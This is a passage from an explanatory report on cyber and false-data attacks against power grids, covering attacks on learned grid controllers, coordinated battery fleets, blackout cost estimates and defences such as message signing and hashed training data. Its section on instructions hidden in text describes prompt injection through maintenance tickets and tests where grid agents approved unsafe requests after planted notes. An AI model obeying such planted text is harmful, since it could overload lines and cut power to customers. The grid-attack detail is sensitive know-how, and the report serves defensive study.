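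The main test grid was a part of the 118-bus system with 36 substations and 59 lines. The attacker could disconnect one line, chosen from about a sixth of the total, at most once every 50 steps. Without attacks, the winning agent from a 2020 competition ran this grid for 738 steps out of a maximum of 864, which is equivalent to three days. Against an attacker that knew the agent's parameters, it lasted 35 steps, or about three hours. Random disconnections cut it to 55 steps, so most of the drop did not depend on choosing lines cleverly. On the 14-bus grid, the agent lasted 813 steps without attacks, 343 with random disconnections and 160 against the informed attacker.

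Keeping the agent secret gave limited protection. An attacker trained against one competition agent cut a different agent's survival from 451 steps to 98.

The team then retrained the 2020 winner while an attacker disconnected lines. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout.

| Opponent during training | No attack | Random disconnections | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
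| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random disconnections | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker raised the agent's survival under its attacks from 46 steps to 333, and the agent no longer failed in undisturbed runs. Under attack, it still lost the grid after little more than a day. Training against random disconnections did not help against the learned attacker and may have made things worse, so the benefit depends on which attacker the agent trains against. The attacker stayed fixed while the agent retrained. A new attacker trained against the improved agent might find other weak lines, and Pan and colleagues left that question for later work.

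More recent studies have not settled the question. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) found that agents trained with an opponent earned less reward during training, but their rewards varied less from run to run, which it interprets as a sign of steadier behaviour. However, consistent training scores are weak evidence that an agent can resist a new attack. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in its own experiments that agents still struggle when an opponent is active.

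### A stability predictor misled through distributed generators

A short circuit can make generators fall out of step, and operators have a fraction of a second to respond. Researchers have trained neural networks to use the first voltage readings after the fault to predict whether the grid will stay stable. In *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked such a predictor on a simulated 39-bus grid. They argued that communication links to the control centre are usually encrypted, but small solar and battery units on customers' premises have weaker protection.

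The attacker controls the measuring electronics of three such units. When a fault occurs, a generative adversarial network (also used in the learned attacks on state estimation) produces a pattern of small voltage disturbances that should mislead the predictor. The attacker then feeds each unit's controller false readings that make it produce roughly that pattern. Phasor measurement units elsewhere on the grid accurately record the resulting voltages, so authenticating or encrypting their readings would not expose the attack.

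The attack cut the predictor's accuracy from 98.75% to 56%. Liu, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 43.29%, the share of previously correct predictions that the attack made wrong. Their earlier method, which altered data in the communication network, had reached 70.67%. The attack also reduced the accuracy of other neural networks it was not designed for, though deeper ones lost less. Attacking larger grids required compromising more units.

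Every successful attack made a stable grid look unstable. Software acting on that prediction might needlessly disconnect generators or customers. The opposite error would be worse because it could keep the software from taking action that the grid needs. The simulation did not include any control action taken in response to the prediction. The attacker has to observe the predictor's inputs and outputs beforehand, and wait for a short circuit or cause one.

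### Instructions hidden in text

Language-model assistants process text as well as numbers, so an attacker can also use text as a false input. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attack in which untrusted text changes a model's output and so takes over what an agent does. This is possible because the operator's request and any document the assistant retrieves reach the model as one sequence of text, and nothing reliably separates instructions from information.

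*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists where such text could enter a control room: equipment descriptions, suppliers' documents, maintenance tickets and notes attached to alarms. In Rafy's example, someone adds an instruction to a work order for the assistant to open a heavily loaded line to clear a fault code. The resulting command has the right format and names a real line, so it passes a format check. Opening the line could overload others or cut off part of the grid.

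This attack requires much less knowledge than falsifying meter readings, because the attacker needs only a way to put text where the assistant will read it, not the matrix $H$ or a copy of the model. No equation links the sentences in a maintenance ticket, so text has no equivalent of the residual test. Telling the assistant to ignore all instructions in documents does not fully solve the problem, because following written procedures is often its job. According to the 2026 survey, separating instructions from data more strictly can make agents much less useful on complex tasks.

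Rafy compares five research systems that apply language models to grid operation. Four can execute actions, and the fifth only answers questions and draws charts. These systems indicate where the research is heading rather than what utilities have installed.

### What tests on grid tasks have found

In an early test, *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) used real smart-grid data and popular models of the time to show that an attacker could insert bad data and extract specialist knowledge from the assistants. Those models are now long out of date, so the result mainly shows which types of attack are possible.

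In Rafy's paper, the system proposed an unsafe action in 84.2% of 500 simulated attacks. However, a program stood in for the language model and chose unsafe actions with a probability that Rafy had set to 84%. A text filter cut the rate to 42%, which also follows largely from the design, since the filter recognised two of the four styles of injection. The experiment tests ways of blocking bad commands and does not estimate how often a real assistant would obey a planted instruction.

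In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) describes November 2026 tests of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 26 solar installations. The agents had to judge whether a group of solar plants could export more power without pushing any customer's voltage more than 5% above nominal. Each tool gave the source of its data, and the agents could also check customers' meters, which the attacker did not control.

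The agents usually checked the estimated voltages against those meters without being told to. But nothing required this check, and the agents approved unsafe requests when given a planted note or a wrong record of which of the network's three phases a solar installation was on. Utility records can contain that second error without any attack. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, about half of them unsafe, so the experiment shows that capable agents can fail this way but doesn't measure how often they would in ordinary work.

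When an attacker falsified the solar plants' data, a conventional software check, which calculated power flow from the same data, approved 95% of the unsafe requests. The agent and the check agreed because both relied on the same false information about the network, as TenneT's controller and control room did in 2019.

CISA and its partner agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, mainly because a model can invent a plausible but false answer even without an attack. They list prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk. They say language models typically belong on a company's business networks, working on data exported from the control network. They recommend sending data out to the AI system instead of giving it standing access to the controls. An assistant used this way cannot open a breaker, but it can still give bad advice to the people who operate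 the equipment.

### How far the simulations apply to advisory tools

In most of the experiments on learned controllers, the agent acts alone and the run ends at a blackout. Tjhay and colleagues describe a more realistic arrangement, in which a dispatcher receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the model's confidence, and can accept it, ask for an explanation or calculate the power flows for an alternative. The simulated survival times are weak evidence of how a grid run this way would fare, because a person can reject a bad action, and relays, reserves and other staff can limit its effects.

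Whether a dispatcher can catch a bad recommendation depends on where the false data enters. If an attacker changes only the agent's copy of the readings, or plants a sentence in a work order, the control-room screens still show the true flows, so a recommendation to open a heavily loaded line would look wrong. If the attacker has corrupted the state estimate, the screen, the recommendation and the dispatcher's calculation all rest on the same false state. In the switching example, the agent would recommend doing nothing about a line that everyone believes is at 83%, and few people would question that recommendation.

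Dispatchers may also check less carefully as they get used to good advice. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when the system fails. None of these experiments measured how often experienced dispatchers would catch a bad recommendation, which is probably the most useful missing number for a utility that uses its tools only for advice.

Many of the results come from test grids of 14 to 39 buses, so real grids could be more or less vulnerable than the results suggest. The 2025 survey calls the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids a significant challenge. A larger grid has more readings for an attacker to falsify, but also more switching choices with nearly equal scores.

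The simulations are most relevant to tasks that are too fast for a person to review. The stability predictor uses a tenth of a second of data, and emergency load shedding has to finish within seconds, so a utility that used learned software for either task would have to let it act unsupervised. Software already controls batteries and flexible loads without approval for each action, although those tasks are slower.

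## How errors across many batteries, inverters and loads could cause a blackout

Battery software already acts without a person approving each action. A single battery acting wrongly is too small to disrupt a national grid, but hundreds of devices making the same error in the same second could.

### Why separate devices can fail together

Suppose 400 batteries of 5 MW each have a 1% chance of failing in any given hour. If they fail independently, the grid loses about four batteries (20 MW) in an average hour, and rarely more than ten. If one cloud platform runs all 400 and the platform has the 1% chance of failing, the average loss is still 20 MW, but the grid loses all 2,000 MW at once in one hour out of a hundred. Each battery's reliability record would look the same in both cases.

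*From Balance to Breach* (Öhrström, Oscarsson et al., 2025) draws on advice from a grid operator and an aggregator (a company that pools small devices and sells their combined response) to describe how such a platform works. A meter measures the grid's frequency about once a second and sends the reading over the internet to a control program in the cloud. The program then sends each battery's management system a command setting how much to charge or discharge.

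One false reading can misdirect every battery on the platform. For example, suppose 1,000 MW of batteries on a 50 Hz grid respond in proportion to the frequency error and reach full power when the error is 0.5 Hz. At 49.8 Hz they should discharge 400 MW. If the cloud platform receives a false reading of 50.2 Hz, they charge at 400 MW instead, leaving the grid with 800 MW less power than the operator expects. A battery that measured frequency at its own terminals would avoid this error, though a false command from the cloud could still misdirect it.

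A shared trading model can have the same effect. If one model plans charging for many batteries from one price feed, a false price like those in Kortmann and Cramer's experiment shifts all their charging to the same wrong hour. If the model also switches abruptly between charging and discharging, as the line-switching agents did between actions, all the batteries reverse together. Companies that use different models and data would spread out the error.

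Software updates can also cause errors in many devices at once. Sandia National Laboratories (2026), a US government research centre, describes a hypothetical case in which an energy-management company sends a bad update to batteries through its cloud. In another scenario, an intruder falsifies the voltage readings inside a battery's management system, which could lead to overcharging and fire.

Large shared failures have already happened by accident. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite an event in 2024 in which about 1.5 GW of data-centre demand disappeared almost instantly. *Nine Days From The Dark* (Walter, 2026), an essay that draws on NERC's reliability report for 2026, describes a loss of 1.8 GW during an otherwise routine fault. The data centres' uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that take over when grid voltage dips, had tripped. This did not require a common platform,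 because similar equipment can react in the same way to the same fault.

In autumn 2026 intruders deliberately did something comparable on a much smaller scale. They took over refrigeration systems in hundreds of shops in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, then struck again in at least six European countries, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). One Swedish supermarket found its fridges set to 50°C. The owners used similar outdated controllers. Many were reachable from the internet, and some had default passwords. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* adds that the Swedish chain ICA counted 23 affected stores, all with equipment connected outside its centrally managed network.

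Neither account mentions any effect on the grid. Assuming a shop's refrigeration draws 50 kW, switching 1.8 GW would take 36,000 shops. The attacks are still good evidence that someone can command many electrical devices with different owners when the owners have all bought the same weak controller, as these had.

### What a sudden loss does to Britain's grid

The first few seconds after a large loss depend on inertia. In Britain the initial rate of change is

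$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{50\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the lost power and $E$ is the energy stored in spinning machines, the product $HS$ in the earlier formula. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, plans for a largest single loss of 1.8 GW. With an illustrative 140 GW-seconds of stored energy, the frequency starts to fall at 1.8 × 50 / 280, or about 0.32 Hz per second.

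NESO's minimum was 140 until February 2024. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) records a cut to 120 in June 2024 and proposes a further cut to 102, which would save about £96 million a year. The table applies the formula to a 1.8 GW loss at each level. The last column gives the time frequency takes to fall to 48.8 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins in Britain.

| Stored energy, GW-seconds | Initial fall, Hz per second | Seconds to 48.8 Hz if nothing responded |
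|---|---|---|
| 140, the old minimum | 0.32 | 3.7 |
| 120, the minimum since June 2024 | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| 102, the proposed minimum | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| 90, the proposed minimum after losing a large plant | 0.50 | 2.4 |

The last row is NESO's planning case, in which losing a 1.8 GW unit also removes about 12 GW-seconds of stored energy. Batteries have no spinning mass, so losing 1.8 GW of them would leave the full 102 GW-seconds.

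NESO wants to keep the rate of change of frequency within 0.5 Hz per second because many small generators have relays that disconnect them when frequency changes too fast. The relays treat a rapid change as a sign that their part of the network has been cut off from the rest of the grid. If they trip by mistake, the disconnected generators add to the original loss.

Fast reserves have to act before the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz. NESO buys them through several services, chiefly Dynamic Containment, which pays batteries and other quick equipment to respond automatically. In early 2025 NESO secured around 2,000 MW of fast response for each trading block, though some of that may not counter a fall in frequency. In a simplified case where reserves rise steadily from zero to 1.8 GW over the first second, a 1.8 GW loss would lower the frequency by only 0.16 Hz on a system with 140 GW-seconds of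 inertia. Real reserves respond in proportion to the deviation, so the frequency would fall further before it settled, but it should stay well above 48.8 Hz.

A swing of 3 GW would exceed the same reserves. Without any response, the frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz in just over two seconds. The reserves would only delay this to about five seconds, because the grid would still be 1.2 GW short once they were fully running. Other plants would help a little, and demand falls slightly as frequency drops. Load-frequency control and dispatch take minutes, so they are too slow to help.

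At 48.8 Hz, relays automatically start to disconnect blocks of customers. If that removes enough demand, the frequency stops falling and most of the country keeps its power. If it doesn't, generators eventually disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse and can bring down the whole grid.

Britain reached the shedding stage on 9 August 2019, when the grid lost more generation than the operator held in reserve. The reserve was 1 GW, the minimum that the operator's rules required, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK battery storage firms eye post-blackout opportunities*. The event affected over one million customers, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026). Shedding worked as intended, and the grid did not collapse.

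NESO now covers the loss of any single registered unit, but it doesn't pay for enough reserve to cover every combination of simultaneous losses. It estimates that this would take more Dynamic Containment than the market can currently supply. The choice is reasonable for accidents because two large plants seldom fail together, but a single fault in a cloud platform can cause simultaneous losses.

### The dispute over hijacked appliances

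Soltan and colleagues (2018) found that sudden changes in the demand of hijacked, internet-connected household appliances could black out a grid, but Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) found that protection systems usually prevent a total collapse. Both studies were published before large batteries were common.

If each heater draws 2 kW, an intruder would have to switch on 900,000 of them within about a second to match Britain's 1.8 GW. The intruder would need to control more heaters than that, because those already running can't add load.

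Load shedding also removes part of the attack, which it can't do when the shortage comes from a failed power station. The relays disconnect whole neighbourhoods, including the hijacked appliances in them. But shedding is designed for a steady shortage. If the intruder turns off the remaining hijacked appliances after the relays have acted, the grid suddenly has too much power and the frequency rises.

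According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, attacks that vary demand in response to the observed frequency are especially dangerous when inertia is low. They note that low inertia first became measurable when demand fell during the pandemic, and that it now persists because inverters are replacing spinning generators. The number of devices that attackers could use is also growing as electric-vehicle chargers and heat pumps are added to older appliances.

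Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a blackout. A grid that disconnects a million customers and then recovers has not collapsed, so Huang, Cardenas and Baldick's result doesn't rule out serious harm. Their conclusion also depends on the grid having protection suited to the problem. Frequency relays can make up for missing power by disconnecting customers, but this can't correct a voltage that is too high and usually raises it further.

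The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what can happen when load shedding does not stop a collapse. Spain lost about 15 GW of generation within seconds, which was close to 60% of its demand and more than eight times the loss Britain's grid is secured against. According to Walter, power was out for roughly ten hours across most of the peninsula. In March 2026 ENTSO-E attributed the blackout to several technical causes and successive disconnections of generators, not to a cyberattack. The blackout is therefore evidence that an inverter-rich grid can collapse, but not that an intruder can cause the collapse.

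### Batteries that feed a swing instead of damping it

A fleet of batteries can also cause trouble by amplifying swings in grid frequency. Batteries normally damp these swings by discharging when frequency is low and charging when it is high. A fleet that does the reverse adds energy to the swing on every cycle, and it may need fewer megawatts to do damage than a fleet that causes a sudden step in power. The Florida turbine's output swung by only about 200 MW in 2019, and the effect was measurable in New England.

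Late data can cause the reversal even when every value and command is genuine. Spain's grid oscillated at 0.63 Hz before it failed, so a full swing took about 1.6 seconds. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* attributes the frequency figure to Rafael Narezzi, who runs a firm that sells security to energy companies. A battery that acts on a reading 0.8 seconds old responds to the opposite half of the swing, so it supplies power when it should absorb it. A cloud controller that receives one reading a second, as in the arrangement Öhrström and colleagues describe, could easily be that late.

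Narezzi suggests looking for this pattern at several sites at once, where nobody has logged a change of settings and the sites share only the platform that dispatches them. The frequency record alone would not be enough, because a battery that switches from charging to discharging in under a second may be doing what its contract requires. The records of who sent which command belong to the manufacturers and trading platforms, not the grid operator.

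Inverters have a related weakness in the control loop that each one uses to track the timing of the grid's voltage wave. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that small, slow changes to the loop's settings could gradually reduce stability while staying below alarm limits. They add that well-designed local controls in small grids can limit the effect of such attacks before any detector reacts. These controls use the inverter's own measurements, so they don't depend on the cloud.

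Data centres could become a similar fleet on the demand side. Their operators increasingly adjust computing work to electricity prices, so a false price could cause a very large change in demand. Zografopoulos and colleagues also argue that ordinary swings in data centres' demand could hide an attack.

### How Centrii arrived at 92.1%

The most widely quoted estimate of the risk comes from Narezzi's company, Centrii. Its *New Modeling Shows 92% Probability of a Major Attack* (2026) puts the chance of a major attack on battery storage by 2031 at 92% under average security practices, 78% with voluntary improvements, and 61% with compulsory certification and regular drills. Centrii estimates that an intruder would need about 1,500 units in Texas, or 5.4% of the fleet there. For Britain, Help Net Security gives 400 units, about 29% of the fleet.

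These unit counts are roughly consistent with the physics. Britain has about 6.8 GW of batteries in some 1,400 units, so 400 average units come to 1.9 GW, just above the secured loss. If they all switched from discharging to charging, the swing would be up to 3.9 GW. The 1,500 Texan units are about 1 MW each, so they total 1.5 GW, or 3 GW with a full reversal. Texas can withstand a larger loss than Britain, so 1.5 GW alone probably wouldn't be enough.

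Centrii also gives a far lower figure of 11 to 21 compromised 2 MW units, which it considers enough to destabilise a regional grid. It extrapolated this figure from the simulations by Öhrström and colleagues, in which an attack using 15% of a battery fleet's power could push the frequency outside normal bounds. Help Net Security points out that Centrii presents the two figures together without reconciling them. On Britain's grid, 21 such units would change the frequency by less than 0.01 Hz per second, so the lower figure can only apply to a small, isolated network.

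Narezzi considers the number of platforms more important than the number of units. A few outside companies and manufacturers control most of these batteries, and several of them dispatch hundreds of megawatts each. If each platform controlled 600 MW, losing the output of three would match Britain's secured loss, and two would exceed it if their batteries switched from full discharge to full charge. Counting platforms is more useful because an intruder wouldn't have to break into 400 sites one at a time.

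The probability estimate has much weaker support. Centrii ran 10,000 simulations with assumed rates of successful break-ins, an assumed 15% yearly gain in attackers' abilities and 25% to 35% yearly growth in storage. Help Net Security objects that nothing like the modelled attack has happened, so the results reflect the assumptions at least as much as the grid.

An invented example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year for five years. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. It falls to 39% if each attempt has a 1% chance, and to 5% if each has a 0.1% chance. Nobody has measured which of these per-attempt chances is right. Repeating the simulation 10,000 times reduces the random error to about 0.3 percentage points, which justifies the decimal place in 92.1% but adds no information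 about the inputs.

Centrii acknowledges that all its figures are "modeled, not observed", but its argument that protecting batteries is one of the best investments available depends on the same assumptions. Certifying the Texan fleet would cost $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion. In Centrii's model, certification lowers the probability by 31 percentage points, which is worth $3.7 billion at the lowest damage figure of $12 billion. If certification instead lowered the probability from 5% to 3%, the benefit at that damage figure would be $240 million.

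### What a blackout would cost

Estimates of what a blackout would cost assume that it happens, so they provide little evidence of how likely it is. In a 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, a cyberattack cuts power to 93 million people in 15 US states. Insurers could lose more than $71 billion, though Lloyd's described the attack as possible but not necessarily likely (Fortune, 2015). IT Brief New Zealand puts the total loss at about $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in an extreme version of the scenario.

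*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, written by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI policy institute GovAI in July 2026, estimates how large a blackout would have to be for a cyberattack to cause $100 billion in losses. About 100 million people would have to lose power for about seven days, roughly ten thousand times the disruption from any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough check supports this ratio. If the 225,000 customers cut off in the 2015 attack in Ukraine each lost power for six hours, GovAI's scenario would be about 12,000 times larger in customer-hours, counting each person as one customer.

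| Scenario | People affected | Cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery attack on Texas | 30 million | $12–65 billion | $400–2,200 |
| Battery attack on Britain | 67 million | £2–10 billion | £30–150 |
| Lloyd's scenario, standard version | 93 million | $243 billion | $2,600 |
| GovAI's threshold | 100 million | $100 billion | $1,000 |

The two battery scenarios come from the same company, but the cost per person is about ten times as high in Texas as in Britain. At GovAI's rate of roughly $140 per person per day, the Texan range would correspond to between three and fifteen days without power for everyone in the scenario. Batteries that push the frequency too low don't necessarily damage other equipment, and Spain restored most of its supply within a day. Losses as large as the Texan figures therefore seem to require more than the battery attack, such as destroyed equipment or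 a very slow restart.

British estimates differ even more. According to Silicon UK, losses reach up to £442 billion over five years in an older scenario where a hostile state bribes an engineer to sabotage the power network. That scenario also covered the water system, but most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how long the disruption would last.

### Which parts of the risk have data behind them

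The best data are on how grids physically respond to sudden losses, which operators have measured on real grids. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) compares its model with a large disturbance on 14 March 2025 and finds a close match. A big enough swing in power can trigger load shedding, but whether an intruder could make hundreds of batteries act together on a real grid has been studied only in simulation.

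Evidence of what attackers can do is incomplete. Intruders have opened breakers in Ukraine, cut off communications with Polish wind and solar sites and taken over refrigerators in several countries, but nobody has publicly shown control of a gigawatt. Centrii assumes that an attacker of intermediate skill has a 35% to 70% chance of getting into a cloud platform within two to five weeks. In Ukraine, intruders spent more than six months inside three companies' networks before they acted.

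Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle to the $100 billion attack. The main limit is the organisation needed to coordinate different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, then keep the power off while engineers try to restore it. AI might matter most here, since the best models in the Frenos tests could already assemble complete attack plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but AI's effect on the scale and severity of attacks remains uncertain.

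According to GovAI's analysis, leading states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but the prospect of retaliation seems to deter them outside war, so making the attack easier for them might not make it more likely. Van der Merwe considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier, and more useful as a trigger for precautions. That is about the damage caused by NotPetya, a 2017 destructive malware outbreak that Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* describes as potentially the costliest cyberattack in history.

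There is almost no data for estimating how often large attacks will happen. No known cyberattack has cut power to a million customers in the eleven years since the first Ukrainian outage. Centrii's estimate of 92% over five years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 40% a year, which would give a less than 1% chance of eleven years without such an attack. Growth in fleets and attackers' skills could mean that the risk was lower in the past. But the record doesn't show that the risk is small either, because even with a 5% chance every year, eleven years without an attack would be more likely than not.

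NESO's own figures are better grounded, but they were not designed to predict a deliberate attack. NESO estimates that under its proposed policy, frequency will fall to 49.2 Hz once in 23 years and to 48.8 Hz once in 30 years. It bases the chances of single losses on records of outages and faults, and those of simultaneous losses on a statistical estimate because there are so few cases. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* summarises an independent review that found the general approach sound but short on detailed validation. Ofgem declined to approve the proposal without more information.

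Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, compared past blackouts and judged it highly unlikely that a cyberattack would cause one affecting tens of millions of people. Cyberattacks on grids have so far been less severe and easier to repair than people feared. The comparison has an advantage over the simulations because it uses real events, but most of those events happened before a few cloud platforms controlled gigawatts of batteries. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes a senior US energy official who thinks intruders have probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting.

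Some attacks may also be missing from the record. Narezzi notes that the Spanish plants that tripped first kept no recordings, and that investigators took eleven months to rule out an attack. An intruder who caused a small disturbance could easily go unnoticed, since a badly tuned battery would leave much the same trace. A blackout affecting millions of people would at least prompt an investigation, so the record probably undercounts small attacks more than large ones.

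## Protecting data on its way to models and controllers

An intruder who wants to use false data against a controller, a forecast or a fleet of batteries has to get it accepted somewhere between the sensor and the software that uses it. Engineers can protect each part of that path, but each protection does little outside its own part. For example, the earlier reading from the line carrying 400 MW may end up in a training set on a vendor's computers.

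### Signing readings and commands

EPRI's *DNP3 (IEEE Std 1815TM) Secure Authentication* (2014), from the US power industry's research institute, describes DNP3 as the most widely used protocol for utility communications. In its basic form, a DNP3 message contains no proof of who sent it. An intruder on the link can change a value from 400 to 560, and the control centre will accept the false one.

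The protocol's Secure Authentication option addresses this by signing messages. In simplified form, the sender and receiver share a secret key $k$, and the sender attaches a tag

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(n, m)$$

where $m$ is the message, $n$ is a counter that rises with every message, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function that nobody can calculate without the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. An intruder without the key cannot make a valid tag for 560, and the counter exposes an old message that someone sends again. An operator who signs only commands still accepts unsigned measurements, so stopping false data injection requires signing in both directions. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, defines comparable protections in its IEC 62351 series for other grid protocols, including those used inside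 substations and between control centres.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US energy and war departments among others, states that most operational technology (OT) networks run without authentication or encryption. Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, so CISA asked operators in energy, water and three other sectors why they don't use them. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, the main reason was cost. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the original did, and some vendors also charge licence fees. Operators also need a system for issuing and renewing certificates, the digital documents that tie a key to a device, and most of those interviewed found that hard. Field staff manage the devices and security staff manage the certificates, so often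 nobody is fully responsible for the work.

Some substation equipment can't protect data in transit at all. *Study of Cybersecurity in Power Automation* (2026), a summary of work on IEC 62351, finds that many device makers do not support three key parts of the standard.

Operators also worry about delay, since certain protection messages inside a substation have to arrive within 3 milliseconds and a slow processor might not sign and check them in time. That is a good objection to signing relay messages, but a weak one to signing the readings used for load-frequency control and state estimation, because the control centre collects those only every few seconds.

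An expired certificate could also make equipment drop a critical message. CISA suggests signing messages without encrypting them, so that the receiver can still read them after the certificate expires. Signing protects integrity, which usually matters more for a voltage reading than the secrecy that encryption provides. However, equipment that ignores expiry dates will also keep accepting a stolen key that should have stopped working.

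Where operators can't change the old devices, they can put a gateway at each end of the link to sign and encrypt the traffic between them. The equipment behind the gateways keeps using its old protocol. This would stop someone who taps the telecommunication line, but it would not have stopped the intruder at the Polish wind and solar sites, who was on the substation's own network, where a gateway doesn't protect the traffic.

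A valid signature shows which device sent a value and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the value is true. The Florida turbine's controls would have received a properly signed wrong voltage. An intruder who controls a field unit can sign false values with the unit's own key. In Ukraine in 2015, the commands came from real workstations, whose software would have signed them. Signing alone would not have revealed TenneT's frozen readings, because that equipment sent a message only when the value changed. Signed messages at fixed intervals would have helped, since a missing message would then have counted as a fault.

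### Network zones and one-way links

Operators divide their networks into zones and put firewalls between them, so that someone who breaks into one zone can't reach the rest. Zoning would have blocked the Polish intruder's route from a wind farm to a heat plant. CISA recommends that remote users enter only through a jump host, a single hardened computer that requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Neither the Ukrainian companies' remote connections in 2015 nor the Polish gateways appear to have required that second proof. CISA also warns that staff can undermine zones by misconfiguring them, writing access rules that are too generous, or carrying USB sticks between them.

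Machine learning makes these boundaries harder to maintain because analysts want live operational data on office or cloud computers. The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners advises operators to push the data out of the control network and give the AI system no persistent way back in. The strictest version uses a data diode, hardware that lets data through in only one direction. The historian sends a copy of the 400 MW reading out through the diode, and an intruder who takes over the analysts' computers can't use that link to reach a breaker.

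A diode doesn't protect the copy after it leaves, so an intruder on the analysts' side can still falsify it. The diode also can't carry anything back, so an operator who wants a forecast to feed dispatch automatically needs an inbound path. The model's output then becomes another input that someone could falsify. The operator can keep out commands and malware by restricting that path to a file of numbers in a fixed format, but wrong numbers can still fit the format.

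Zones also do little against an intruder who has a valid login and uses the operator's own software, as in Ukraine in 2022. To catch such an intruder, staff have to monitor traffic inside the zone. One method learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. Another lists the commands and states that engineers consider valid and flags everything else. CISA notes that message timing is useful even when messages are unsigned, because an impostor sending alongside the real device makes that device appear to send messages too often.

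### Backup channels that fail separately

The backups at TenneT and the Florida plant only repeated the faulty signal. A backup channel protects data only if it starts at a different sensor and shares no cable, gateway, key or software with the main channel. Lines leased from different telephone companies may still run through the same duct.

Sending a measurement over two independent channels lets staff detect that one value has been falsified, but not which one. If one channel shows 400 MW and the other 560 MW, they need a third source, such as the meter at the far end of the line. An intruder in the control centre can also change both values after they arrive, so separate channels protect the data only in transit.

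### Access to the historian

Most people who use a historian only need to read it. It is sensible to let SCADA add readings and analysts read them, but to let nobody overwrite them. Corrections then go in as new entries beside the old ones. CISA and its partners advise operators to control who can view and change OT data, and their worked example requires a log of every access and change. The operator should send those logs to storage outside the control network. A copy held elsewhere would have survived when the Polish intruder reset the firewalls.

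CISA also recommends that the control network keep its own accounts, with no trust relationship to the office directory. If the credentials stolen from the larger Polish heat plant also worked on its historian, the intruder would have had access to the archived data too.

Control rooms often share one login per desk, since an operator in an emergency can't stop to sign in. CISA accepts this for existing systems, but the log then shows which account acted but not which person, which makes it less useful against an insider. Access control also can't help with values that were false before they reached the database, or with estimates that replaced missing readings, as could happen with Nova Scotia's meters. Estimates need a flag that stays attached to the value, because an analyst who loses the flag will train on estimates without knowing it. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National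 Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, treats missing or altered descriptions of data as a risk in their own right.

### Signed and versioned training data

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one digit of one reading changes the fingerprint completely. An operator can chain the fingerprints together:

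$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, d_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the set of records for day $t$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous day's fingerprint. If someone later lowers the demand recorded for an August afternoon, that day's fingerprint and every later one will change, so staff can check two years of data against a single recent value. They have to sign that value and keep it away from the archive, because an intruder who can rewrite the records can also recalculate an unsigned chain.

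NSA and its partners recommend storing data in a ledger that users can only add to. Anyone who revises the data signs the revision, which is added as a new entry. Before training a model, developers should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database. This check would stop a poisoning attack that lowers the stored demand for hot afternoons from 40 GW to 38 GW.

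The check detects only changes made after the data enters the chain. In Sánchez Collado's substation experiment, the extra commands were already in the traffic when the operator recorded it, so signing the recording would not have exposed them. Signing data closer to the meter gives an attacker less time to alter it first. Weather records and outside market data often arrive unsigned, and the best an operator can do is fingerprint them on arrival.

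Dataset versions help most after a break-in. A utility that knows which dataset produced which model can go back to the last version from before the intruder arrived and refit from there, provided it knows when that was. At the larger Polish plant, suspicious activity began at least seven months before the attack that made it obvious, so refitting from clean data would have meant discarding at least seven months of data.

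NSA and its partners also suggest using the speed of change to tell poisoning from drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. They say slow change is probably drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This seems a poor guide for power grids, because a new data centre also changes the records abruptly, and an attacker can imitate drift by making small changes over many refits.

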